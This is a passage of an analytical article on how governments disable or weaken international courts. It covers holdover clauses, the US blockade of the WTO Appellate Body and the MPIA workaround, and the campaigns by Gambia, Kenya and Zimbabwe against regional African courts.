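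Several courts use screening panels, which assess candidates before governments or parliaments choose judges. Since 2010 a panel of seven people, including former EU judges and members of national supreme courts, has interviewed nominees for the EU court. It also reviews judges whom governments want to reappoint. Its opinions are confidential and governments can ignore them, but they have led to the rejection of several candidates. The equivalent panel for the European Court of Human Rights doesn't hold interviews, and some governments have disregarded its advice or failed to ask for it in time. In west Africa, chief justices from countries without a judge on the regional court draw up a ranked list of three candidates, from which governments choose.

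Researchers haven't established whether screening makes judges more independent. It can keep out a minister's underqualified friend, and the better-qualified judges who pass may worry less about losing their seats if they have good prospects elsewhere. But a highly qualified candidate who shares the government's views would probably still pass. Who selects the panel members also matters, because a court whose president helps select them gains some influence over the choice of its future judges.

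### When a term ends without a successor

All of these procedures depend on somebody eventually filling the seat. If nobody does, a holdover clause protects the court by keeping a judge in office until a successor is ready. Under Article 13 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, judges "shall continue to discharge their duties until their places have been filled". Even after they are replaced, they finish any cases they have begun.

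Under a holdover clause, if a government refuses every candidate, the current judge stays and the seat is not left empty, so refusing is pointless for a government that wants her gone. Larsson and colleagues therefore present holdover as a way to stop one state from disabling a court. Alter, James Gathii and Laurence Helfer recommended it for the SADC Tribunal in southern Africa, but governments did not adopt it.

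Under a consensus rule, however, holdover gives the same power to any government that likes the judge's rulings. It can reject every successor, and a nine-year term may become fifteen. The judge also loses the security of a fixed term once it has expired, because governments can end her service whenever they agree on a replacement. If she wants to stay, she has a reason to please the state blocking her replacement, even at a court that bans reappointment. The International Court of Justice largely avoids this problem because governments elect its judges by majority, so no single state can keep a judge in office by refusing to replace her.

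## What happens when one state can stop a court from being staffed?

The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body stopped taking appeals in December 2019 because the United States blocked replacements for judges whose terms had ended. It was the WTO's highest court, with seven judges who served four-year terms, renewable once. When one government challenged another's trade restrictions, a three-person panel ruled first, and either side could then appeal on a point of law to three of the seven judges.

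Every WTO member sits on the Dispute Settlement Body, which appointed the Appellate Body's judges by consensus. Consensus means that no government at the meeting formally objects, so a single objection can keep a seat empty. *The Uniqueness of WTO Court Elections as Compared to other Multilateral Courts* (Dobre and Charnovitz, 2020) compares the Appellate Body with three courts whose judges are elected: the International Court of Justice, the International Criminal Court and the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea.

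Governments used the WTO's dispute system heavily. Jennifer Hillman, an American trade lawyer and former Appellate Body judge, told the Senate Finance Committee (2020) that they had filed nearly 600 requests for consultations, the step that opens a WTO dispute. The United States had brought 124 cases and defended 155, according to *U.S. Refusal to Appoint Members Renders WTO Appellate Body Unable to Hear* (2020).

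### Screening the candidates

Governments tried to influence the court through appointments long before the blockade. Elsig and Pollack (2012), in *Agents, trustees, and international courts*, surveyed every appointment over 15 years. At first, governments wanted a judge from their own country but otherwise looked mainly for legal and policy experience. After some rulings that hurt their interests, they began to question candidates about particular legal issues, supporting those who shared their views and opposing those who seemed too activist.

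Much of the American anger was about anti-dumping duties. A company dumps goods when it sells them abroad for less than it charges at home, and the importing country may impose a duty to make up the difference. Suppose a foreign firm charges $100 for a machine at home and sells two in the United States, one for $90 and one for $110. On average it isn't dumping. But under a method called zeroing, American officials would count the dumping on the $110 sale as zero instead of minus $10, so it wouldn't offset the $90 sale. They would find $10 of dumping on sales of $200, and could charge a duty of 5%.

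The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against zeroing. *You're Fired! International Courts, Re-contracting, and the WTO Appellate Body* (Zaccaria, 2022) uses 22 interviews with officials, former judges and experts to trace the US response. The United States had previously nominated people with a range of legal views, but it began choosing candidates who agreed with it and blocking some of the EU's nominees. *Vetoing WTO Appellate Body Judges' Reappointments* (Cox) lists James Gathii, a Kenyan law professor, among the people the United States blocked.

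There is less evidence that governments used reappointment to influence sitting judges. Elsig and Pollack call the evidence anecdotal in an early version of their paper, excerpted in *The Politicization of the Appellate Body Nomination Process* (2011). In one of the anecdotes, from 2011, the United States declined to support Hillman for a second term and gave no reason. The economist Gary Hufbauer, quoted in *More on Appellate Body Nominations* (2011), said people were bound to suspect that Washington disliked her decisions and wanted a more attentive judge.

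In 2016 the United States was more open about its reasons. On 12 May it announced that it would block a second term for Seung Wha Chang of South Korea. Good Authority's *The U.S. is causing a major controversy in the World Trade Organization* reports that the United States objected to his part in a series of decisions. The Appellate Body didn't publish individual votes, but this gave Chang little protection. Its reports named the three judges who had heard each appeal, so the United States could hold him responsible for rulings he had joined.

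The United States denied that it was punishing Chang for cases it had lost, and it had not been a party to some of the disputes it cited. It complained, among other things, that he and his colleagues had written at length about questions they did not need to decide. This is a legitimate criticism of a judge, but refusing him another term also warned the other judges. *AB members challenge US over reappointment of Seung Wha Chang* (Kanth, 2016) reports that the six remaining judges wrote to the Dispute Settlement Body that the decision put trust in their independence at risk.

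No other government openly sided with the United States at a meeting on 23 May, according to *US stands alone in vetoing reappointment of Chang to AB* (Raja, 2016). But Inside Trade's *U.S. Slammed At DSB For Blocking Korean Appellate Body Reappointment* reports that governments generally agreed they should discuss how much authority the court had. They also discussed limiting judges to a single term, which the United States opposed because it wanted to be able to refuse a second term to judges it thought were performing badly.

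The Obama administration still wanted a working court, and in November 2016 it agreed to two new judges, which brought the bench back to seven.

### From seven judges to none

The Trump administration, which took office in January 2017, blocked every appointment and reappointment.

| Date | What happened | Judges left |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Ricardo Ramírez-Hernández finished his second term | 6 |
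| August 2017 | Hyun Chong Kim resigned | 5 |
| December 2017 | Peter Van den Bossche finished his second term | 4 |
| September 2018 | Shree Baboo Chekitan Servansing finished his first term, and the United States refused him another | 3 |
| December 2019 | Ujal Singh Bhatia and Thomas Graham finished their second terms | 1 |
| November 2020 | Hong Zhao finished her first term | 0 |

Four of the seven judges had served the maximum and had to leave, and Kim left by choice. The United States could therefore disable the court without removing any judge mid-term. It only had to keep objecting while the terms ran out. Appeals stopped within three years of Trump's inauguration.

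Other governments had plenty of warning. *EU Selection Process for Appellate Body Candidates* (2016) shows that the EU began looking for Van den Bossche's successor more than a year before he was due to leave. By November 2019, 116 members were sponsoring a proposal to start filling the vacancies, but the United States rejected it.

Zaccaria suggests that the administration blocked every candidate because choosing individual judges had not given it control of the court. But a total blockade also prevents a government from influencing judges by threatening to refuse their reappointment, because a judge who expects the United States to refuse everyone gains nothing by pleasing it. The last judges continued to rule against the United States, including in a dispute with Canada over duties on glossy paper.

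### The American complaints

In February 2020 the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) published a 121-page report arguing that the Appellate Body had "strayed far from the limited role" that governments gave it (USTR 2020). USTR accused the judges of reviewing facts when they could only decide questions of law, and of giving opinions that weren't needed to settle the case. It also objected to particular interpretations, including those on zeroing and on when a state-owned company counts as part of the government.

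Steve Charnovitz, an American trade lawyer, dismissed the report as "sophomoric" in his *Statement on USTR Report on the Appellate Body* (2020). He thought its real message was that WTO judges should let the Trump administration continue its protectionist measures, and pointed out that the United States had lost more cases than any other country. Those losses give Washington a motive to complain, but they don't show that its complaints are wrong. A country that other governments often sue could also lose many cases because the court exceeded its powers.

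The United States also objected to the Appellate Body's use of precedent. The judges had held that panels should follow the Appellate Body's earlier interpretations unless they had "cogent reasons" not to. The United States argued that this made rulings binding on every member, when under the WTO agreements only the members can adopt binding interpretations. The text of the agreements supports that argument. But companies need to know whether a tariff is legal before they invest, and they couldn't if each new panel ignored earlier rulings. Most courts give some weight to their earlier decisions for this reason.

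The complaint about deadlines is harder to answer. The dispute settlement rules give the judges at most 90 days to decide an appeal, but they often took longer. In USTR's *U.S. Statement at the Meeting of the WTO Dispute Settlement Body* (2018), American officials asked whether the court was free to "effectively re-write" the rules. Other governments replied that vacancies had created a backlog and that the United States was responsible for it. But many reports were already late before 2017, so the blockade explains only part of the delay.

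The United States also objected to judges finishing appeals after their terms had ended. Rule 15 of the Appellate Body's working procedures allowed this if the other judges authorised it. The Appellate Body wrote that rule itself, whereas the International Court of Justice has the same protection in its Statute, which governments accepted. The United States argued that only governments could decide who was a judge. The rule is still useful, because replacing a judge in the middle of an appeal may mean hearing the case again.

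Most of the procedural complaints had possible remedies. In 2019 David Walker, New Zealand's ambassador to the WTO, drafted a decision that reaffirmed the 90-day limit, restricted judges' work after their terms ended and said that rulings do not create precedent. The United States said the draft did not address its concerns because the judges had ignored clear rules before and might ignore new ones.

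Hillman told the Senate that the WTO had become unbalanced, with strong dispute settlement and weak negotiation. This imbalance partly explains why American frustration built up over twenty years. The United States could not override rulings it disliked, because in practice doing so also required consensus.

### Why reversed adoption did not help

The WTO's founders took away the veto that losing governments had under GATT. Under a rule called negative consensus, the Dispute Settlement Body adopts a report unless every member agrees to reject it. The rule worked even during the blockade. In March 2020 the United States called the ruling in the paper dispute invalid, because two of the judges had finished their terms before issuing it and the third allegedly had improper ties to the Chinese government. Canada replied that the report was valid, and the Dispute Settlement Body adopted it over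 the American objection.

But the founders kept ordinary consensus for appointments, so any one state could block them. A state that lost a case could not stop the ruling once the judges had made it, but it could prevent later rulings by blocking appointments until the court had no judges.

Both defaults applied at a meeting on 24 November 2026. Brazil asked for a panel to examine new American tariffs, and the United States objected, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). That objection can only delay the panel, because a government has a right to one if it asks again at a later meeting, as Folha de Pernambuco's *Tarifaço* explains. The United States also objected to starting the selection of Appellate Body judges, and that objection has no time limit.

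The founders also let either side in a dispute ask the WTO's Director-General to choose the panel's members if the two sides can't agree on them. Nobody has a similar power to fill a seat on the Appellate Body.

### Appeals into the void

The blockade also weakened panel rulings. The Dispute Settlement Body can't adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending. While there are no judges, the appeal stays pending, the ruling doesn't become binding, and the winning government can't get permission to retaliate under WTO rules. Trade lawyers call this "appealing into the void." It gives losing governments back the veto that negative consensus was supposed to remove.

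The United States appealed a panel report this way within days of the court's closure, in a dispute with India over duties on steel. It told the Dispute Settlement Body that it would talk to India about how to proceed, and the two governments later said they were looking for a solution. SUFE's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles* records that the United States appealed another panel report, on tax credits, in early 2026. Other governments have used the same tactic. Indonesia appealed in 2022 after losing to the EU in a dispute over Indonesian restrictions on nickel ore exports.

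Governments now bring disputes to the WTO about a third as often as they did before the paralysis. They opened nearly 600 in the organization's first 25 years, or about 24 a year, while The Jakarta Post reports 55 in the almost seven years since the paralysis began, or about eight a year. The blockade may not be the only cause, since the pandemic also disrupted trade diplomacy and some governments now prefer to retaliate without asking for a ruling. Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the WTO's Director-General, calls it a myth that the system isn't functioning and told reporters that governments were still bringing disputes.

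Some losing governments do accept panel reports. In the two years to March 2026, members adopted five without an appeal and settled eight other disputes themselves, according to EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. Okonjo-Iweala thinks this is how the system was meant to work. But when the loser can appeal into the void, a government that has won before a panel may accept a poor settlement because the alternative is a ruling it can't enforce.

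### A substitute court

In April 2020 the EU and 18 other WTO members, including China, Brazil, Canada and Australia, set up the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). Article 25 of the dispute settlement rules already let two governments agree to arbitrate a dispute, so they didn't need American permission. Participants promise that, while the Appellate Body can't hear appeals, they will take appeals in disputes with each other to arbitration instead of filing them with the Appellate Body.

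The arrangement has a pool of ten arbitrators, three of whom hear each appeal. They are selected by rotation, as Appellate Body members were, whereas the parties in ordinary arbitration pick their own arbitrators. In this respect the arrangement works more like a standing court. The participants choose the pool by consensus, so they have kept the rule that disabled the Appellate Body. The rule is less dangerous among governments that all chose to have a court, but one of them could still change its mind and block appointments.

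They also took some American criticisms seriously. Arbitrators have 90 days to rule, unless the parties agree to more, and can limit the length of submissions or suggest that parties drop some claims.

By March 2026 the arrangement had 61 participants, counting the EU and each of its member states separately. Barbados, Liechtenstein and Moldova were the latest to join. It covers a dispute only if both sides have joined, so if a third of all governments join, it covers only about one in nine pairs of governments. The share of trade it covers is higher, because the participants include China, the EU and Japan, but the United States has not joined.

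Only two of the participants' appeals had reached a decision by March 2026. The first, in 2022, concerned Colombian anti-dumping duties on frozen fries from Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands. Colombia lost on most points and later told the WTO that it had removed the elements that broke the rules, according to SUFE's *WTO members grant EU authorization to impose countermeasures against US*. The second, in 2025, concerned an EU complaint about Chinese court orders that stopped patent holders from suing in other countries.

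Okonjo-Iweala argues that the number of appeals is the wrong measure of the arrangement, because its main benefit is that members have given up appealing into the void. This is reasonable, since a losing government may accept a panel report if it knows it can't escape by appealing. But the governments that join are probably those already most willing to obey rulings, so their compliance may owe little to the arrangement.

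The MPIA shows that supporters can rebuild much of a court without the state that disabled it, provided the treaty leaves them a legal route, but they can't restore its authority over that state. A government with a complaint against the United States still has no guaranteed appeal, and if it wins before a panel, the United States can block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

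### Could the other members have voted?

By November 2026, 132 WTO members, about four-fifths of the total, had sponsored the proposal to fill the vacancies. That would have been enough votes if appointments had needed only a majority.

The WTO's founding agreement allows majority votes when members can't reach consensus, but it makes an exception for the Dispute Settlement Body, which appoints the judges. That body has to follow the dispute settlement rules, which require consensus, so members could not appoint judges by majority vote.

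Pieter Jan Kuijper, a former head of the WTO's legal division, argued in 2017 that members could vote as a last resort in the General Council, where the exception does not apply. Under the rules, vacancies "shall be filled as they arise", which some governments interpret as a legal duty. On this view, the United States was using a procedural rule to stop members from doing what they had all promised to do.

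The argument has some appeal but a serious weakness. The General Council and the Dispute Settlement Body consist of the same governments, meeting under different rules. If they could avoid the consensus requirement by meeting as the General Council, the requirement would mean very little. Changing it would be hard, because amending the dispute settlement rules also takes consensus, and governments may not use a binding interpretation to get around the amendment procedure.

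Even if a vote was lawful, governments had reasons to avoid it. According to Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026), they disagree about most aspects of WTO reform but broadly want to keep making decisions by consensus. This is another example of the joint-decision trap, since a government that helps to outvote the United States on judges may later be outvoted itself on farm subsidies or industrial policy.

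The supporters also had to consider how the United States would respond. Trump had threatened in 2018 to leave the WTO, and the paper dispute suggests that his government would not have recognised judges appointed over its objection. They could have had a full bench that the United States ignored, and lost the consensus rule that protected their own interests. The MPIA let them appeal disputes among themselves with much less risk.

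### Reform talks

A former Appellate Body judge told Zaccaria that the blockade was meant to pressure the WTO into meeting American demands. A blockade gives other states a reason to make concessions only if they believe the blocking state will let the court reopen in return. Fortnam (2020), in *USTR*, reported that in June 2020 Robert Lighthizer, the US Trade Representative, told Congress that if the Appellate Body never came back, "that would be fine". By then, at least, the administration preferred no court to the old one.

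Howse's *Unappealable but not Unappealing* describes how the Biden administration kept the blockade and said that governments should reconsider appeals as part of wider reform. In June 2022 WTO members set themselves a deadline of 2024 to fix dispute settlement. The United States circulated a paper in 2023 that contained no proposals. In February 2024 Marco Molina, a Guatemalan diplomat coordinating the talks, produced a draft text. Its section on appeals contained only the words "Work in Progress", according to ECIPE's *WTO dispute settlement reform hinges on Washington*. Guatemala reportedly dismissed Molina a week later, and the members missed their deadline under his successor.

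*Timeline* reports agreement only on making dispute settlement easier for developing countries to use, and some differences remain even there. A ministerial conference in Yaoundé in March 2026 produced no meaningful outcome on reform. McLoone (2026) reported in *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* that the General Council also ended a two-day meeting in October without concrete decisions.

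Meanwhile, the sponsors have brought their proposal to almost every regular meeting of the Dispute Settlement Body. McLoone reported that the United States blocked it for the 100th time on 25 September 2026. The United States blocked it for the 102nd time on 24 November, citing 56 examples of overreach between 2000 and 2019. Colombia, speaking for the sponsors, said reform talks were no reason to leave the seats empty. The United States replied that it couldn't accept a fully working Appellate Body while the talks continued. Without a deadline, this position lets it keep the court closed until the members agree.

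One option they discussed in October was to make panel reports final. This would end appeals into the void, and the Director-General's power to appoint panellists would make it hard for one state to block a case. But governments would lose the chance to correct a panel's legal mistakes, and different panels might interpret the same rule differently. Applying the change to every member would also require consensus, so any government that wanted to keep the option of appealing into the void could block it.

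## What happens when governments act together to close or narrow a court?

Three African governments tried to weaken regional courts after losing cases in the 2000s. Gambia's proposal failed. Kenya got much of what it wanted in 17 days. Zimbabwe's effort took almost four years, but by the end its region had no working court.

*Backlash against International Courts in West, East and Southern Africa* (Alter, Gathii and Helfer, 2016) compares the three campaigns. The researchers held more than 50 interviews and two workshops, starting in West Africa in 2011 and covering the other two regions in 2013–14. They spoke to judges, government officials, human rights lawyers and staff of the regional organisations, and also used rulings, press releases and news reports. The interviews were important because governments made many of the decisions in closed meetings, but many interviewees had taken a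 side.

Each of the three courts belonged to a regional economic community and had begun work in the 2000s. States accepted a court's compulsory jurisdiction by joining its community, and individuals could sue governments directly. Governments normally changed the courts' rules by consensus.

These campaigns aren't typical of how governments treat international courts. In *Backlash against International Courts*, Madsen, Cebulak and Wiebusch (2018) distinguish pushback from backlash. Pushback is an attempt by a government or another critic to influence future rulings, while backlash leads to major reform or closure and usually takes collective action. They warn that studying only successful attacks gives a biased picture. Alter and her co-authors partly avoid this by including Gambia's failed campaign, but they chose all three campaigns because the threats were credible. Their comparison can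 help explain why attacks succeed, but not how often governments attempt them.

### Gambia's proposal fails

The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) had 15 members when Gambia attacked the ECOWAS Court. A 2005 protocol let the court hear human rights complaints from people who had not first gone through their national courts. In 2007 a press freedom group filed two complaints on behalf of Gambian journalists whom the authorities had detained and allegedly tortured.

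Gambia ignored the first case. In June 2008 the court ordered it to release the journalist, Ebrima Manneh, and pay him $100,000. The second journalist, Musa Saidykhan, had escaped abroad and showed clear signs of torture. Gambia called his case an affront to its sovereignty, but the judges rejected its objections in June 2009.

Three months later, Gambia asked ECOWAS to amend the court's rules in six ways:

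- the court could apply only human rights treaties that the accused state had ratified;
- people would have to use their national courts first;
- they would then have 12 months to file a complaint;
- complaints could not be anonymous;
- the court could not hear a case that was before another international body;
- governments and complainants would have a right of appeal.

The first two changes could have stopped cases like Saidykhan's, because Gambia had not ratified the UN Convention against Torture and its president, Yahya Jammeh, tightly controlled the national courts. The proposals still looked modest, since many human rights bodies have similar rules.

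The ECOWAS secretariat, the permanent staff who organise the governments' meetings, told the judges about the proposed amendments and contacted lawyers and rights groups. Eleven groups issued a joint statement against the amendments, and two organisations asked the ECOWAS Court for an emergency order to stop them. A committee of legal experts from the member states then recommended leaving the court's powers unchanged, and the justice ministers agreed a week later.

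Accounts differ on whether the ministers rejected Gambia's proposals unanimously or by nine votes to six, or whether Gambia withdrew them. If six governments supported Gambia, its defeat was less decisive than it looked.

According to Alter and colleagues, Gambia still did not pay either journalist, even after the court awarded Saidykhan $200,000 in 2010. But the court kept its powers. It also survived a delay of several years in appointing new judges, because a holdover clause in its protocol let the existing judges stay in office until seven new judges replaced them in 2014.

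### Kenya rewrites the treaty

The East African Community had three members in 2006: Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda. Its treaty requires each country to hold an election for its seats in the East African Legislative Assembly. Kenya instead divided its seats among political parties according to their strength in the national parliament. Opposition politicians challenged this at the East African Court of Justice.

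On 27 November 2006, in *Anyang' Nyong'o*, the East African Court of Justice barred the East African Community from recognising Kenya's nominees to the new Legislative Assembly until it had decided the case. The injunction delayed the opening of the new Assembly by more than six months.

Kenya first tried to get the court abolished, but Tanzania and Uganda refused. Tanzanian officials thought the idea too extreme. Uganda's president, Yoweri Museveni, hoped to lead a future East African federation and did not want the Community to collapse.

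Kenya then pressured the two Kenyan judges, one of whom was the court's president. Its solicitor general visited the president's chambers and asked both to leave the case, threatening to accuse them publicly of corruption if they refused. They stayed, and their colleagues supported them unanimously. At the hearing, Kenya had to withdraw its complaint against one of them because the government had earlier praised his service and wished him well at the regional court. The judges found no reason to doubt the other's impartiality.

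Kenya had more success amending the treaty. The three presidents endorsed changes to the court on 30 November, three days after the injunction. On 7 December Kenya's attorney general, Amos Wako, chaired a meeting to finalise amendments he had drafted. Ministers approved them the next day. Uganda, Tanzania and Kenya adopted them on 11, 12 and 13 December, and the presidents gave their final endorsement on 14 December while attending an unrelated meeting.

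The amendments created an Appellate Division above the existing court, which became the First Instance Division. They gave private parties only two months to challenge a government's action. They also added grounds for suspending or removing a judge over alleged misconduct in the judge's home country, so a government could endanger a judge's seat by opening an investigation against her.

The Community's treaty required governments to consult the public and private groups, but there is no evidence that the secretariat told them about the plans. The East African Law Society sued. In 2008 the court agreed that the procedure had broken the treaty, but it left the amendments in force because it considered the breach unintentional and unlikely to happen again. Alter and colleagues think the court criticized the governments but gave in to them on substance.

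Kenya asked Tanzania and Uganda to help it evade the original ruling, but they declined. In May 2007, Kenya held new elections under rules that followed the court's interpretation.

### Zimbabwe empties the bench

European governments helped fund the Southern African Development Community (SADC) and wanted it to have a credible way to settle disputes. Its members therefore created a tribunal modelled on the European Court of Justice, though several would have preferred arbitration or mediation. The tribunal began work in Windhoek, Namibia, in 2005.

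Michael Campbell, a white Zimbabwean farmer, sued two years later, after President Robert Mugabe's government moved to seize his farm. Another 77 white farmers joined the case. The Tribunal ordered Zimbabwe to leave Campbell on his land while the case continued. Mugabe's supporters then kidnapped and beat Campbell and his son-in-law and burned their farm.

In November 2008 the judges held that Zimbabwe had denied the farmers access to the courts, discriminated against them because of their race and failed to pay fair compensation. They noted that most of the seized land had gone to members of the ruling party. One judge dissented on discrimination, reasoning that any land reform would mostly affect white people because they owned most of the farmland.

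The Tribunal could have been more cautious. Zimbabwe argued that the judges could not enforce the SADC treaty's references to human rights until governments adopted a separate protocol, and Alter and colleagues think the judges could reasonably have accepted this argument. The judges could also have ruled only on access to the courts, which would have given the farmers a mostly symbolic victory. Instead, after Zimbabwe ignored the judgment, they twice held it in contempt and referred it to the Summit, the meeting of SADC's heads of state.

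Zimbabwe's justice minister, Patrick Chinamasa, replied with a 42-page memorandum. He argued that too few states had ratified the Tribunal's protocol, so the Tribunal had never legally existed and its rulings were void. SADC's justice ministers eventually rejected this argument. They found that a 2001 treaty amendment had brought the protocol into effect without ratification (International Commission of Jurists, *Regional legal consultative meeting on the SADC Tribunal review process*, 2011).

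By then the legal argument mattered less, because the Tribunal was running out of judges. In August 2010 the Summit commissioned a review of the Tribunal. Five judges' terms were about to end, and Zimbabwe had withdrawn its own judge the year before. The Summit filled none of these seats, which left four judges, too few to accept new cases.

In his review, the Cambridge lawyer Lorand Bartels rejected Zimbabwe's arguments and recommended that sitting judges stay on unless the Summit replaced them. The justice ministers supported this and wanted to reappoint the existing judges, but Mugabe blocked the reappointments at a special summit in May 2011. The official statement said that a moratorium on cases would continue, though it is unclear whether the heads of state ever formally voted for one.

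In 2012 the ministers offered a compromise. Individuals could still sue governments, but the Tribunal would not hear human rights cases until governments agreed to a further legal instrument. All its earlier judgments would remain valid. At the August summit Mugabe opposed this too. The published statement called for a new protocol limiting the Tribunal to disputes between states.

Several people told Alter and colleagues that the heads of state had actually sent the question back to the ministers, and that Zimbabwe and members of the secretariat had altered the statement. SADC has never released the signed decisions, so outsiders can't check their account.

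The remaining judges' contracts had run out by mid-2013. In August 2014 nine leaders signed a new protocol that removed individuals' right to sue and let a state leave the Tribunal's jurisdiction with 12 months' notice. Campbell's lawyers did enforce part of one award in South Africa, where Zimbabwe paid about $20,000 to stop the courts from seizing its property there.

The vacancies changed what other governments could gain by holding out. Suppose a supporter of the Tribunal values the original court at 10, a court for disputes between states at 2, and no court at 0. While the judges are in office, failing to agree on reform leaves the supporter with 10, so it should refuse Zimbabwe's terms. Once the bench is empty, failing to agree leaves it with 0, so it has reason to accept a court worth 2 even if Zimbabwe never persuades it that the proposal is good.

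### Why did the results differ?

Alter and colleagues think the main reason was how well the courts' supporters could mobilise. This depended on whether secretariats followed the procedures for consulting outside groups, and on how organised those groups were. Delay and publicity gave supporters time to expose a government's motives and made it harder for other governments to go along quietly.

In West Africa, the ECOWAS secretariat had worked with human rights groups for years and gave them advance notice, which let them attend the meetings that decided the court's future. The East African Law Society had members, money and an office near the court, but it could do little about amendments that governments agreed in 17 days. In southern Africa, the lawyers' association depended on irregular contributions from national bodies and had poor relations with the secretariat. Better-funded groups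 there had foreign donors, which let Mugabe dismiss them as fronts for the West.

However, the courts also differed in other ways that could explain the results.

| | ECOWAS Court | East African Court of Justice | SADC Tribunal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members at the time | 15 | 3 | 15 |
| Subject of the disputed rulings | Detention and torture of journalists | Choice of members for a regional assembly | Seizure of white-owned farms |
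| Influence of the hostile government | Small state with few friends | Largest economy in its region | Weak economy, but a widely admired leader |
| If a term ends without a successor | Judge stays | Heads of state decide | Protocol sets no rule |
| Secretariat | Informed judges and outside groups | Did not consult outside groups | Helped at first, then excluded them |
| Time from ruling to collective decision | 16 months | 17 days | 45 months |
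| Result | No change | New appeal level, short deadline and wider grounds for removal | Empty bench, then a protocol ending private complaints |

The consensus rule can't explain the differences by itself, because all three communities used it. But persuading two other governments is much easier than persuading fourteen, which probably helped Kenya. The rule's effect also depends on which decisions require consensus. Gambia needed the others to agree to its amendments, while Zimbabwe could disable the Tribunal just by refusing to agree to appointments, as the United States later did at the WTO.

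SADC's founding treaty let three-quarters of the heads of state adopt a protocol, so they could have changed the Tribunal's rules without Mugabe. But they sought consensus, and he used that to demand his own terms. Under the existing rules, they needed everyone's consent to fill the Tribunal's seats.

A holdover clause, which lets judges serve until they are replaced, might have saved the Tribunal. Its protocol required governments to fill a vacancy within three months but didn't provide for what would happen if they failed. In West Africa the judges stayed on. Alter and colleagues think SADC's omission was an oversight rather than a deliberate means of control. They also suspect that a ruling on white-owned land might have destroyed even a better-protected court. They may be right, but with a holdover clause in place, Zimbabwe would have needed the other governments to remove the judges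 openly, and it had failed to persuade them to annul the rulings or declare the Tribunal illegal.

Land was a more dangerous subject than torture. No government wanted to defend the torture of journalists, while many African leaders had to deal with land ownership inherited from colonial rule. According to a former official of the SADC lawyers' association, Zimbabwe's argument was "if it happens to us, it happens to you next". Alter and colleagues reply that sympathy over land did not make the result inevitable, because the justice ministers repeatedly supported compromises that would have preserved private complaints. This is a fair point about the ministers, but heads of state made the final decision, and they may have been less willing to confront Mugabe over land.

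Gambia's weakness must also have made its proposals easier to refuse. But Alter and colleagues point out that many pending cases at the ECOWAS Court were against Nigeria, the most powerful state in the region. Other governments therefore had their own reasons to want a weaker court, yet they rejected fairly mild limits. In 2013, though, an ECOWAS meeting recommended creating an appeals body, one of the ideas Gambia had proposed. Governments may have objected less to the idea than to Gambia's reasons for proposing it.

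A regional parliament made less difference than one might expect. Only East Africa had a strong one, the East African Legislative Assembly, which had pressed governments to appoint the court's first judges. Three of its members had also brought the court's first case. The amendments still passed in 17 days, while the ECOWAS Court, whose region had only a weak parliament, kept all its powers. The East African Assembly may have been less able to help at the time because the court's own injunction had kept the new Assembly from opening.

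It is also hard to tell whether secretariats influenced the campaigns or responded to them. SADC's executive secretary, Tomaz Salomão, publicly contradicted Mugabe's claim that the 2010 summit had suspended the Tribunal. His staff later became less open, as Mugabe refused every compromise and other leaders gave way. By then, officials may have been adjusting to a defeat they could no longer prevent. Likewise, the ECOWAS secretariat may have found it easier to follow the rules because the government it was resisting had so little influence.

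Three cases aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. The best test would be a case where they predict different results, such as a powerful state attacking a court that has both a holdover clause and an open secretariat. If the court survived, the attacking state's influence would look less important. Researchers would still need a case involving a court with only one of these protections to learn which had saved the first court.

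### What happened to the courts afterwards

The Law Society of South Africa sued over President Jacob Zuma's part in closing the SADC Tribunal, as Media Defence's *Current Status of the SADC Tribunal* recounts. Zuma had joined the decision to suspend the tribunal and had signed the 2014 protocol. In 2018 a high court in Pretoria ruled that he had breached the constitution. Later that year the Constitutional Court upheld the ruling and ordered the president to withdraw South Africa's signature from the protocol.

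The ruling bound only South Africa and could not return judges to the Tribunal in Windhoek. But it encouraged supporters elsewhere, who began a regional campaign to revive the Tribunal, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *Will South Africa fight for the SADC Tribunal’s revival?*. Lawyers later won a case in Tanzania too. National courts can therefore limit what a government does to an international court, but here they acted seven years after the suspension, when the Tribunal had long been without judges.

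Zuma and Mugabe had both left office by 2018, but the Tribunal has not reopened. In October 2024 South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, said SADC was preparing amendments that would go to the heads of state at their summit the following August. *SADC makes tentative move to revive suspended Tribunal* (Fabricius, 2025) found that the amendments never reached that summit. The justice ministers had instead asked for a meeting of legal experts by the end of October 2025. The results would then go through two groups of ministers before reaching the heads of state.

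The justice ministers returned to the subject at Victoria Falls in June 2026 and agreed to continue national consultations, according to Zhakata's *Sadc urged to speedily ratify legal instruments*. Governments also have to decide whether individuals will be able to sue again. One legal expert told Fabricius that a court limited to disputes between states was more likely.

SADC governments can appoint judges when they want to. On 30 November 2026, six new judges joined the SADC Administrative Tribunal, which is separate from the original Tribunal (allAfrica, *SADC Administrative Tribunal Honours Outgoing Justices and Swears in New Members*, 2026). The Administrative Tribunal handles employment and administrative disputes within SADC and its institutions (SADC, 2026), so it poses little threat to presidents. Saai, a farmers' group that campaigns for the original Tribunal, had asked the justice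 ministers to treat the two bodies alike and appoint judges to both.

The East African court became bolder in some ways after Kenya's campaign. Under the treaty, the court will receive human rights jurisdiction once members agree on a protocol, which they have not done. In *Katabazi*, decided in November 2007, the judges nevertheless agreed to hear complaints about human rights abuses if lawyers presented them as breaches of the treaty's basic principles. Such cases came to dominate the court's work.

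The two-month deadline has limited this expansion. Suppose police detain someone unlawfully on 1 January and still hold her in June. The First Instance Division has treated detention of this kind as a continuing violation, which would let her sue in June. The Appellate Division has applied the deadline strictly, which would have required her to sue by the beginning of March. Some governments have escaped credible human rights complaints as a result.

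In November 2023 the First Instance Division dismissed a challenge to an oil pipeline from Uganda to Tanzania because campaign groups had missed the filing deadline, and the Appellate Division rejected their appeal in November 2025. By then the Community had eight members, so a government that wanted to repeat Kenya's campaign would have to persuade seven others instead of two.

The ECOWAS Court also kept its powers and still hears human rights complaints, because other governments defeated Gambia's proposal. But it now covers fewer states, since Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger left ECOWAS in January 2025, leaving twelve members.

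### A court with an expiry date

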